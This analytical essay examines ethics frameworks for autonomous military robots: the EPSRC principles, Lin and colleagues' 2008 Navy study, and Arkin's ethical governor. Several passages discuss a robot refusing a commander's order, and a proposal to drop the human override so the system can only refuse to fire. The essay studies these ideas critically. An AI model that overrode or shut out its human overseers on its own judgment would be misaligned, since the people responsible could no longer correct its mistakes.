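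Only the first of these is a rule for people, though engineers would have to meet the other two. The third is useful for weapons such as the Phalanx, whose supervising sailor needs a workable handover of control. But Murphy and Woods accepted that there is sometimes no time for one, and that a designer may then be right to deny the human an override. Their rules do not cover whether to arm robots at all. One engineer could take "the highest standards of ethics" to mean a ban, and another could take it to mean a thorough test programme.

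British researchers went further in September 2010, when a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five principles at a retreat held by the research councils for engineering (EPSRC) and the humanities (AHRC). The principles went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) formally published them in *Principles of Robotics*. The group rejected Asimov's laws because they address robots as if they were people, and argued that designers and users should be subject to the law instead. Winfield (2011), one of the drafters, presented the principles as moral precepts for everyone from researchers to the people who maintain robots.

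Under the principles, people should not design robots as weapons, except for national security, and should make robots that comply with the law, including privacy law. Robots should be safe and secure. Nobody should use the illusion that a robot has feelings to exploit vulnerable users. It should always be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains that the group meant the first three principles as corrections to Asimov's laws. She recalls that the academics in the group agreed that the greatest moral danger was that people identify with robots so eagerly that companies and governments could set the machines up as responsible for human lives.

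The exception for national security exempts most of the robots covered in this report from the first principle. Boden and colleagues defend the principle for civilian robots on the grounds that robots are tools with many uses, like knives, and that the public will not accept them as safe if some are built to hurt people. They give no comparable argument for the exception. Their commentary mentions warfare, but "national security" is broader and could cover a sentry gun on a peacetime border. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners give robots "self defence" capabilities, so a shop's robot may not stun a thief, even though the exception allows an army's robot to carry a machine gun.

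Noel Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, challenged this principle on ethical and legal grounds, among others. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, made the more basic objection that the drafters had started without an adequate idea of what it means to be human. BS 8611, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots, nonetheless incorporates the principles, according to Boden and colleagues.

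The principles on responsibility have no military exception. Boden and colleagues write that whenever a robot breaks the law, one or more humans are legally and morally responsible. A victim can use a register to find out whom to approach, but it cannot show that the named person deserves the blame. Sparrow doubted that anyone would deserve it in the case of autonomous weapons. Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, commends the demand that humans accept responsibility, but she asks whether it is enough for designers to follow existing law, and how robots' own lack of moral responsibility should affect their deployment.

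### Top-down, bottom-up and the virtuous robot

Lin and colleagues still saw a place for building morality into robots. They drew much of their discussion from *Moral Machines* and thought operational morality would suffice only in a very limited setting, where designers can foresee every situation and program the right response. Robots would need functional morality as they became more autonomous and their surroundings less predictable.

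Wallach and Allen distinguish two ways to build it. A top-down designer chooses an ethical theory and turns it into an algorithm. The theory might be Kant's, which allows only actions whose rationale everyone could adopt, or utilitarianism, which requires the action with the best total consequences. Before a robot can calculate those consequences, somebody has to decide whose welfare counts and how far ahead to look. Lin and colleagues warn that a utilitarian robot might still be calculating after the time to act had passed. It might also conclude that it should kill an innocent person to prevent a riot.

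In the bottom-up approach, designers let the machine learn from experience and reward good behaviour, somewhat as children are taught. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers should simulate a child's mind and educate it. Another bottom-up method is artificial evolution, in which engineers repeatedly test a population of programs and breed from the best. But to select the most moral programs, they need a measure of morality that a computer can apply, and defining one brings back much of the problem the method was supposed to avoid. Learning systems also do badly when they have several goals or encounter something new, and a trained neural network does not come with an explanation of its choices. Lin and colleagues considered the learning methods of 2008 too rudimentary to teach a machine morality.

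They therefore preferred a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, because they thought people acquire morality in roughly this way. Their model was virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that focuses on a person's character rather than the rules they follow. People acquire virtues through practice, which resembles machine learning, and a list of virtues can serve as a top-down standard. They rejected making robots generally altruistic, since an army does not want its robots to be kind to everyone. A virtuous military robot would be fierce to enemies and helpful to allies, and would reliably tell them apart.

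Virtues in this theory depend on roles, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. Lin and colleagues notice that having no conscience could then count as a virtue in a hitman, so they add that a true virtue must also help human life as a whole to flourish. This condition is hard to apply to their robot, because whether fierceness in battle helps humanity depends on whether the war is just, and nobody was proposing to let the robot decide that. Without such a judgement, calling the robot "virtuous" means little more than that it does its military job reliably.

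Lin and colleagues asked only that, for the foreseeable future, engineers give a robot a "virtuous partial character" and keep it out of situations that this character cannot handle. The laws of war and the rules of engagement would take the place of a full morality. Like Asimov's laws, these are top-down rules, and Lin and colleagues conceded that they are more complex than his and leave more room for vagueness and contradiction.

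### The obedient robot and its commander

The robot would also have what Lin and colleagues call a "slave morality", meaning that it cannot choose its final goals or overwrite the laws of war in its program. (Nietzsche used the phrase differently, for the values of the weak and resentful.) The robot can still choose how to carry out an order and learn better ways of doing so. Designers must never allow "rampancy", in which a machine rewrites its own basic goals.

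They argue that, from a Kantian point of view, such a machine would leave no robot ethics to discuss, only the ethics of whoever commands it. They do not fully accept this view, because they think the consequences of using robots also matter, but they use a similar idea to answer Sparrow on responsibility for war crimes. They argue that a robot that cannot intentionally disobey is a tool, and that officers are responsible for their choice of tools. A Nazi soldier who pleads that he was following orders is different, they say, because he could have refused.

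The argument works for a simple tool but less well for a robot that chooses its own means, because much of the law on conduct in war is about means. An order to clear a building of enemy fighters may be legal. Any crime would lie in how the robot carries it out, for example by firing through a door with a family behind it. Lin and colleagues would answer that the laws of war programmed into the robot limit its choice of means. But the robot still has to apply those laws to the family behind the door, because the commander is not there to do it.

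The programmer's ethics also still matter. Lin and colleagues make an exception for deliberate misprogramming and for manufacturing faults that the officer did not know about, and they add that a procurement officer might be to blame for inadequate testing. But software that works as intended can also contain moral decisions. They ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die as well, and suggest that it may need a specific number to decide. Whoever enters that number makes a moral choice for every commander who later uses the robot, and those commanders may not know what the number is.

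Lin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example of a refused order. An officer orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and because it is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, it does not attack. Lin and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the army should defer to the officer or to the robot, which may have better information, and who is responsible for what happens next.

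Elsewhere they count such refusals as an advantage of robots, which would reject immoral orders "unlike human soldiers who are trained to unfailingly follow all orders". This is wrong about soldiers, who have a legal duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. It is also hard to reconcile with a robot that "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". The two claims are consistent only if the robot obeys the people who programmed its limits first and the officer in the field second. In that case, the programmers' ethics need discussing as well as the officer's.

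## The 2008 report for the US Navy and its test of acceptable risk

A robot that follows the laws of war can still malfunction, mistake a child for a fighter or do something its programmers did not foresee. Lin and colleagues devoted a chapter of their Navy study to how much of this risk is acceptable. They concluded that an army may deploy an autonomous robot once long testing shows that it makes no more mistakes, on average, than a typical soldier. But their own account of software testing makes it hard to see how anyone could show that a robot meets this standard.

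### Why the Navy paid for a study of ethics

The authors thought the Office of Naval Research was a fitting sponsor because the Navy used or planned to use robots in the air, on land, on the surface of the sea and under it. They wanted to guide research without hindering it, so that military robots would not face a backlash like the one against genetically modified food. The biotechnology industry had dealt with worries about such food only after the public reacted, and the backlash had slowed the industry's progress.

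Lin, Bekey and Abney were surprised that the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* never used the word "ethics". They also wrote that it ignored the risks of robots, apart from one sentence on privacy. This criticism is slightly unfair, since they quote its description of armed uninhabited systems as "highly controversial" and its call for a gradual approach as each one proves reliable. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uninhabited by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin, Bekey and Abney feared that these deadlines would encourage poor design.

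The study has eight parts. The first two are an introduction and a survey of existing robots, and the next four cover programming morality (including Asimov's laws), the laws of war, legal liability and risk. The seventh lists 24 problems, and the eighth gives conclusions. The authors use "ethics" to cover social, political and cultural effects as well as right and wrong, so the list includes a new space race and the possibility that soldiers will trust one another less when a robot is filming them.

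### The law as a stand-in for morality

Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct and about how morality relates to law. Lin and colleagues hoped that engineers could avoid both disputes by programming a robot to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement. These rules already exist in writing, and an army can load different rules of engagement for each mission. A robot with a narrow job, such as patrolling a border, would not need a complete morality. They thought that in war the line between legal and illegal is a "reasonable approximation" to the line between right and wrong.

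The plan depends on the rules being clear, and the authors are inconsistent about whether they are. In the chapter on programming, they write that the rules "make clear what actions are legal and illegal for robots". Yet they concede, as in their comparison with Asimov's laws, that the rules are vague and can contradict one another. Besides the choice between one commander and five civilians, they ask whether the rule to minimise collateral damage forbids an attack that would kill more civilians than combatants, or even one that would kill more than half as many civilians as combatants. They also ask whether killing the commander would justify $10 million of unnecessary damage. Nobody had set precise figures for these limits, and the authors doubted that anyone could easily do so.

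A programmer has to set such figures in advance, so the stand-in brings back the moral dispute it was supposed to avoid. The problem is small where civilians are rare, as around a warship at sea, but serious in a city.

### What makes a risk acceptable

The risk framework comes from a business ethics textbook by Joseph DesJardins. Lin and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm and safety as relative freedom from it, since even stepping onto a lawn carries a tiny chance of being hit by a meteorite. They discuss five factors in whether a risk is acceptable: consent, informed consent, the affected population, seriousness and probability.

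Consent is a reasonable test of acceptable risk for employees and customers, who can often refuse a risk, but it is a poor test in war. The report begins with second-hand smoke, which is more objectionable than first-hand smoke because the passive smoker did not agree to it. It then turns to Sparrow's argument about responsibility and concludes that only the military command, and specifically the commanding officer, consents to the risk. In the report's own comparison, the officer is the smoker and a civilian near an armed robot is the passive smoker. The officer's choice may make him answerable for what happens, but it cannot replace the consent of the people nearby. The report acknowledges that noncombatants "clearly did not consent" and moves on to whether anyone must at least inform them.

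*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* concludes that the morality of deploying robots does not depend on informed consent. It argues that enemy soldiers have no right to know what weapons they face, because surprise is a legitimate tactic. An army should minimise the danger to its own soldiers, but they have no general right to safety from its weapons. The report also says that civilians have no right under the laws of war to know their level of risk, and that explaining it to them in detail might even look like terrorism.

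Elsewhere in the study, however, the authors would allow armed sentry robots to guard an area only if "it is clear to everyone" that trespassers will be presumed to be enemies. This amounts to a duty to inform civilians, which is sensible because a civilian who knows about the robot can stay away. The authors also ask whether commanders should warn their own troops about unusual new robots, as with explosives or anthrax, and whether consent matters at all if soldiers cannot refuse the work.

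The remaining factors are who might be harmed, how seriously, and how probably. Civilians should not have to bear the same risks as soldiers, so the authors would have "serious moral qualms" about any robot that causes more collateral damage than human troops do. They judge seriousness by proportionality. Soldiers legitimately run the risk of being killed but not of being tortured, so a lethal robot may be acceptable where an automated torture device never would be. Probability is a separate factor because a very serious harm can be very unlikely, such as a 10-kilometre asteroid ending humanity. A good weapon is likely to harm the enemy and unlikely to harm civilians. The authors ask what probability of serious harm is acceptable but give no figure.

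The framework's five tests therefore reduce mostly to one, because consent and informed consent drop out and, for civilians, the other factors depend on whether the robot does at least as well as a human soldier.

The authors state this comparison as an average number of mistakes, which can be misleading. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill one civilian in every 1,000 engagements and robots do so at the same rate. If the army sends robots into five times as many engagements because it is less afraid of losing them, five times as many civilians will die. The robots still pass the test, even though civilians are in much more danger. This worry is realistic because Lin and colleagues expected each robot to do the work of many soldiers.

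Lin, Bekey and Abney also considered who should decide whether a risk is unacceptable. They rejected leaving it to individuals, because people's fears vary and civilians have not volunteered for the risk. They also considered relying on what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would believe, but doubted that regulations or a robot could reproduce such a person's judgement in the field. They thought a remote "kill switch" would help only after something had gone wrong. They chose an objective standard based on evidence and expert testimony.

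The 2008 report described acceptable risk as partly a social construction and suggested that a survey of what Americans believe about it might help. Such a survey would have left out most of the civilians near American robots in the wars of the time, who would have been Iraqis and Afghans.

### The first-generation problem

An objective standard needs evidence of how often a robot makes fatal mistakes, and the most direct way to get that evidence is to use the robot in war. This is the first-generation problem. Lin and colleagues write that an army may have to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". A company can fix faulty internet software with an update, but updating a robot can't reverse the deaths its first version caused.

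The authors proposed testing in stages. Engineers would start with artificial environments that had no people in them and make the trials increasingly difficult. The robot would meet civilians only after a long training programme and a safety inspection. A robot that did badly would stay out of service. The authors accepted that no amount of testing could rule out "horrible mistakes", but they thought it could give "effective rational confidence" that robots would make fewer of them than soldiers. In their view, this would relieve most of the main concerns about risk.

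The authors are less confident in section 7.3. They write that engineers already test robots, but that certifying one as free of errors is difficult and perhaps impossible. Battlefields are more complex and changeable than test sites, and users routinely find new errors even in tested commercial software. The authors conclude that it is unreasonable to expect tests to catch every flaw.

These two passages do not strictly contradict each other. A car maker can know that one model crashes less often than another without knowing every fault in either. But an average measured in tests is a guide to war only if the tests resemble war, and the report's first reason for doubting tests is that the two differ. Enemies would also look for ways to fool the robot, including ways no tester had thought of.

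Tests without people are particularly weak evidence because they cannot show whether the robot can tell a child from a fighter. Testers could add actors and unloaded guns, but people behave differently when they know that nobody will shoot them.

The number of trials needed is another obstacle. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot makes a fatal mistake less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent and realistic trials with no fatal mistakes. If programmers then changed the software, or the robot continued to learn, the results would apply only to the earlier version. Testers would also need the error rate of human soldiers for comparison, which Lin and colleagues do not supply.

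Staged testing is still much better than sending an untested robot to war, because it can reveal common errors and keep the worst machines out of service. But it cannot remove the first-generation problem, because some civilians will be exposed to the robot before anyone knows its real error rate.

### A robot that refuses an order

Even a well-tested robot may reach a different conclusion from its commander. In the study's example, a robot detects children in a house full of insurgents and does not attack. Lin and colleagues left open whether the army should defer to the officer or the robot, but the answer depends on why the two disagree.

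The officer may not know about the children. In that case the robot should hold its fire and report what it has detected. The officer can then withdraw the order. If he repeats it, he does so knowing about the children, which makes it easier to hold him responsible.

The sensors may also be wrong. The report stresses that a robot's decisions about lethal force would always rest on probabilities, not certainty. The robot might classify a group of small adults as children, even though the officer has a reliable report that the family left the day before. If the army always deferred to the robot, the insurgents could escape and kill someone else.

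The hardest case is when the robot and the officer both correctly identify who is in the house but reach different conclusions about whether the attack is worth the deaths. Better sensors cannot settle this difference. Taken literally, an instruction to minimise civilian casualties would forbid any attack that might kill a civilian, so the software must contain some threshold. Elsewhere, the study describes a hypothetical robot that withholds a missile because civilians greatly outnumber the insurgents in a house. The officer could reasonably ask why a ratio that a programmer chose months earlier should replace his judgement about this house.

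An override would let the officer correct a sensor error or a badly chosen threshold. It would also let him force through an unlawful attack, and the report favors law-abiding robots partly because they would refuse such orders. It separately suggests procedural safeguards against rogue officers who override a robot's programming. One could be a second officer's approval, if there is time to get it. Until that approval comes, holding fire seems the better default unless people in the house are shooting at someone, because the officer can still order the attack later but cannot undo a strike.

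The override also affects who is responsible for the outcome. If the commander had no way to make the robot attack, it is hard to blame him when the insurgents get away, even if the robot is his tool. Lin and colleagues add that letting robots refuse orders might widen the circumstances in which human soldiers may refuse them, "for better or worse".

### Two accidents, checked against later findings

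The authors wrote that military robots "have already failed on the battlefield" to show that the danger was more than theoretical, but their two main examples do not support this claim.

One was the South African cannon, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers during an exercise on 12 October 2007. Lin and colleagues relied on a *Wired* story published six days later, so they counted 14 wounded, where later reports gave 15. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, on the soldiers' first day of using live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing the cannon when it fired for an eighth of a second. In the first days, ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software glitch, although its spokesman said the assumption was that the problem was mechanical.

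The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced the results of the official inquiry on 25 January 2008. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the board found a mechanical failure involving the lever that selects the gun's hand motor. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police blamed "a mechanical error" and ruled out human negligence and a software glitch.

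This was almost eleven months before the date of the Navy study, which does not mention it. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) repeated the original account in *Robots in War*, a condensed version of the study. However, outsiders had only the official summary. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later defence minister confirmed that the full report was complete, and an opposition politician was still demanding its publication.

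The other example was SWORDS, the armed robot that the US Army had sent to Iraq. The story began when Kevin Fahey, an Army official, said at a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The Navy study cites The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008), which reported that a robot had apparently tried to aim at the soldiers around it. But the blogger opswarfare's *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"* (2008) reproduced the original *Popular Mechanics* passage, according to which Fahey had also confirmed that the robots never opened fire when they were not supposed to.

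Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reported that the manufacturer called the story "an urban legend". In the *Wired* article *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a spokeswoman described three uncommanded movements. In one, an overheating motor shut off and the robot slid back down a slope. She said SWORDS was not autonomous and could not shoot anyone without orders. The robots were still in Iraq, but under restrictions. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* quotes a follow-up in which *Popular Mechanics* called the online rumour false but said the robot's "technical issues" were still a mystery.

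Lin and colleagues were more careful about SWORDS than about the cannon, since they reported the denial and wrote that the full story had apparently not yet come out. But neither case was a failure of an autonomous weapon in battle, and neither involved software choosing the wrong target. The cannon accident happened in training and had a mechanical cause, and SWORDS was remote-controlled and fired at nobody.

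The cannon had just come out of repair, so its case does support the more modest claim that dangerous faults can survive inspection. Both cases also complicate the first-generation problem. The report assumes that an army learns what a robot's errors are once the robot has made them. In both cases, however, the first explanations were wrong or incomplete, and the report relied on one of them after an inquiry had rejected it.

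### Recommendations, and the case against a pause

The study ends with eight preliminary conclusions. Lin and colleagues recommend aiming for robots that behave at least as ethically as soldiers. They ask the military not to rush, to test rigorously and to clarify who is responsible for accidents. They consider target recognition one of the most urgent problems and suggest ways around it, such as robots that attack only machines or weapons. They also want a better balance between secrecy and disclosure, having found very little public information about American plans for robots in space.

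Lin, Bekey and Abney do not say who should run the tests, what error rate a robot must achieve or who could stop a deployment. Some vagueness is fair in a preliminary study, but their objective standard of risk cannot be used until someone settles these points.

The authors rejected a moratorium on research. Its supporters might appeal to the precautionary principle, which the authors took to mean slowing or halting work until its possible catastrophic risks have been dealt with. They thought this might be right for some technologies, but argued that many of the problems with robots were not "imminent enough" and that ethicists could study them while engineers continued to work. They added that caution conflicts with the outlook of engineers and military planners. That is true, but it shows only that the people a pause would restrain would dislike it.

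Their discussion of proliferation contains a better argument. Many countries were developing autonomous robots, so a country that stopped alone would mainly handicap itself. This counts against a unilateral ban but not an international one, and the authors say a solution would probably require new treaties.

The claim that the problems were not imminent fits poorly with their warning about Congress's deadlines, the first of which was only about a year away. Those deadlines, however, concerned uninhabited vehicles, which need not be autonomous. They also call testing and gradual introduction a "moral minimum", which amounts to a pause on deployment until a robot passes the tests. They therefore disagree with supporters of a moratorium mainly about research.

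Studying the ethics in parallel is useful only if the military is willing to wait for the answers. Sharkey had warned that defence organisations might instead point to the ethicists working on the problem to justify going ahead. Lin and colleagues replied that such lip service would be easy to spot, for example from low funding or ignored advice. But they admitted that by then it could be too late for the people harmed.

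The report drew a fairly large audience for a technical document. The university's repository has recorded 24,336 downloads, though this does not show how many people read it or agreed with it. The Times of London drew attention to the report, which prompted a long post on the blog Rough Type. *The artificial morality of the robot warrior* praised the "fascinating" discussion of programming but objected that Lin and colleagues had not asked whether ethics can be separated from emotion. They had in fact written that a virtuous machine might need emotions or something that works like them, but they did not reconcile this with their claim that robots would commit fewer war crimes because they have no emotions.

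In a comment on the post, a reader named David Evans described a meeting in London the year before between ethicists, military lawyers, officers and engineers. He recalled that they concluded that deploying such a weapon might itself be a war crime unless its makers could program the rules of engagement into it or guarantee that everyone in range was a combatant. He wrote that the procurement officials were shocked to realise they might be paying for weapons that would be illegal to use.

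## Arkin's case that robots could behave better than soldiers

Officials who worry about buying illegal weapons would welcome a robot that could not break the law. Arkin wanted to build the laws of war into a robot's software, and he argued that such a robot could obey them more reliably than soldiers do. He made the argument in his 2007 technical report, his 2009 book and a 2010 article. It runs roughly as follows:

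1. Soldiers regularly violate the laws of war, even after training.
2. Robots would lack some of the causes of these violations, such as fear, anger and the need to protect themselves.
3. Engineers can make a robot obey the laws of war.
4. Therefore robots could reduce the unlawful killing of civilians, even if they sometimes fail.

The conclusion depends on what one compares the robot with. In his 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin wanted robots to behave better than human soldiers under comparable circumstances, but did not expect them to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". Lin and colleagues set a slightly weaker standard, asking only that a robot make no more mistakes than a typical soldier. Comparing robots with soldiers is attractive because civilians also die in wars without robots. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a battle and robots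 would kill five, refusing to use robots until they are perfect would mean five more civilian deaths. But to apply this reasoning, one needs to know how often soldiers kill civilians, as well as how often robots would.

### What troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers, which Lin and colleagues also used, came from the US Army Surgeon General's office. The office sent a team to study the troops' mental health at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, and Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) is the team's 89-page final report. It was the fourth such study of the war but the first to include questions about battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the news story *U.S.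 Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007).

About 10 per cent reported mistreating a non-combatant, which meant unnecessarily damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking a civilian. Damage to property was about twice as common as violence. Troops with high levels of anger, high levels of combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment.

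The survey also asked about attitudes. Human Rights First reported that 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of each group would treat them all as insurgents. Some 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

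These answers are good evidence that misconduct was a real problem. The true share of offenders was probably above 10 per cent, because people tend to hide acts they could be punished for. But the survey does not give a rate of war crimes. None of the findings Arkin quotes shows how many respondents had unlawfully killed anyone. The 10 per cent is also a share of people, not of engagements, so nobody can compare it with a robot's error rate.

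The attitudes are even weaker evidence. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official argued that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. This cannot be true of everyone, given the 10 per cent, but she was right to distinguish opinions about torture from acts of torture.

The survey also measured the wrong kind of misconduct for Arkin's comparison. A robot has no motive to kick a civilian or smash furniture. Its most likely error is to mistake a civilian for a fighter, and the survey did not measure how often soldiers do that. Robots could therefore eliminate most of the misconduct in the survey and still kill more civilians than soldiers do.

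### What a robot would lack

Arkin's best reason for optimism is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether an approaching driver is a bomber may die, so he may shoot too early. An army could order a robot to wait and would risk only a machine. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) wrote that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own survival, but admitted that there was "no guarantee" that designers would build robots this way. They would also let a robot defend nearby soldiers, in which case waiting would again put human lives at risk.

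This advantage does not require autonomy, however, because the operator of a Predator is in no danger either and can wait just as long. Arkin could reply that remote operators still make bad decisions, and he cites press reports that blamed a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

Designers can also leave out anger and panic. Arkin adds a less familiar human weakness called "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. He thinks it contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots need not have this weakness, but a similar one can arise if a program gives so much weight to its first classification of a target that later evidence hardly changes the result.

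Arkin's remaining reasons are that robots will have better sensors, can combine information from more sources, and could monitor the conduct of the soldiers around them. Monitoring is a sensible response to the survey's findings on reporting, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do it too.

Emotions can also restrain soldiers. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of a group of American soldiers in the Second World War fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Arkin presents these figures, which historians have since questioned, as evidence of how hard it is to create soldiers who will fight. But if the figures are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a robot would lack that reluctance as well as the anger.

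Not all war crimes start with soldiers' emotions. Arkin lists revenge, profit, genocide and the punishment of a population among the motives for killing civilians, and says that these forms of thinking are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts". He is right, but several of these motives belong to commanders and governments. A government that wants to terrorise a city could buy robots without Arkin's software.

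### The ethical governor

Arkin offers a software design as evidence that a robot can obey the laws of war. Its central part is the ethical governor, which he named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a "bolt-on component" between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

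In their notation, the robot proposes a response ρ from the set P of all its possible responses. If ρ is lethal, the governor checks whether it belongs to the subset of ethical lethal responses. If it does not, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ø, which means the robot does not fire. It also notifies the operator and the robot's planning software.

To make this check, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders allow attacks). It then applies two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. For example, one forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and require attacks on certain targets. The robot may fire only if no prohibition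 applies and at least one obligation does, so even a lawful target may be attacked only if someone has ordered attacks on targets of that kind.

The governor then searches for a weapon and a release position that will destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. How much harm is acceptable depends on the target's military importance, which the prototype scored from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage at 1 and a high level at 5. As in the Navy study's example of the commander and the five civilians, somebody has to make this moral judgement before the robot leaves its base.

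In one of Arkin's test scenarios, a simulated uninhabited aircraft finds an enemy convoy in a kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The control software proposes to attack every enemy it identifies. The governor finds no prohibition on attacking the convoy and an obligation to engage enemy convoys. It then tries release positions for a 500-pound bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify the civilian deaths. Eventually it finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the aircraft attacks.

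Arkin wanted the governor to follow what the philosopher Michael Walzer called double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths rather than simply accept them as side effects. The prototype did this only in part. It started with the most effective weapon and tried a weaker one only if the first had no acceptable release position, so it settled on the bomb without checking whether a Hellfire missile would spare the taxi. In the prototype's made-up figures, the Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet, but the Hellfire was only 20 per cent effective against such a convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. A commander might reasonably choose the bomb, but here the programmers had already made that choice by deciding which weapon the software would try first.

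In another scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as cultural property. The researchers based this on a September 2006 news report about US forces that had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The software therefore matched the US forces' restraint but did not improve on it.

Both scenarios also give the governor correct information about who and what is on the ground. Sharkey objected that no robot could reliably tell civilians from combatants. Arkin and colleagues assumed accurate identification in their research, though they conceded that it was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They therefore showed that software can apply some rules of war to facts it already has. Obtaining those facts in battle is a separate and harder problem.

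### The "guilt" variable

The second component, the ethical adaptor, restricts a robot's weapons after the robot has done more damage than it predicted. The adaptor stores a number called guilt, which cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. As the number rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. When the number reaches a set maximum, the adaptor disables all weapons, though the robot can still do reconnaissance.

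After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its estimate. If the damage is sufficiently worse, the adaptor adds

guilt = a(β − θ),

where β is a weighted total of the harm, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. An operator's criticism can also add to β. In the researchers' example, a mission of medium importance has an a of 0.75. Each civilian death has a weight of 1, each level of unexpectedly high civilian casualties a weight of 50, and each level of unexpectedly high damage to buildings a weight of 25. One friendly casualty has infinite weight and takes the robot straight to the maximum.

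In the example, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that there will be no civilian harm, but the attack kills two civilians and badly damages a building. With θ at zero, the adaptor adds 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75 points to a score that has a maximum of 100, which disables the bombs. The robot then attacks a second target with a Hellfire missile and again kills more civilians than it estimated. This brings the score to the maximum and disables all its weapons.

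The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the bad estimates account for the rest. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths and judged them acceptable, its own assessment would have added no points. The variable is therefore mainly a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Such a penalty is useful, because a robot whose predictions are wrong should stop dropping bombs, but it is quite different from guilt. The researchers stressed that the numbers were arbitrary placeholders, but the scaling factor is still a doubtful policy because it lets a robot make more mistakes on important missions before it loses its weapons.

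The name is a good example of the human terms for software that Sharkey objected to. Arkin and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote, where they write that the robot does not experience guilt and that the word refers only to a variable. That would be a complete answer if they kept to it, but they also contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion". A robot that spares the wounded because a rule requires it is being obedient, and calling this compassion makes the machine sound more trustworthy than the evidence warrants.

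### The responsibility advisor

The third component, the responsibility advisor, is for the people who send the robot out. It checks an operator's name, military identification number and latest training date, then offers a list of missions that a superior has approved. It shows the operator each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator must accept each one and finally type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

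The advisor also manages overrides. Any operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Making it fire against the governor's decision requires authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". As with the refused order in the Navy study, nobody could then correct a mistaken refusal.

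The researchers tested the advisor with a team member acting as an inexperienced user. One test used footage of an Apache helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man, and the advisor displayed the relevant rules. Further experiments would still have to test whether people who read the rules obey the law more often.

### What the project built

All three components ran in MissionLab, a robot simulator from Arkin's laboratory, though the advisor was only partly finished. The team did not demonstrate them on an armed robot or in the field. The original design also included behaviour that would respect the rules from the start, so that the governor would seldom have to intervene, but the project's final report to the Army does not list this among the implemented parts. Arkin told the Army that the project had completed all its goals. That is fair for a three-year proof of concept, but the goals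 did not include showing that a robot outperforms soldiers.

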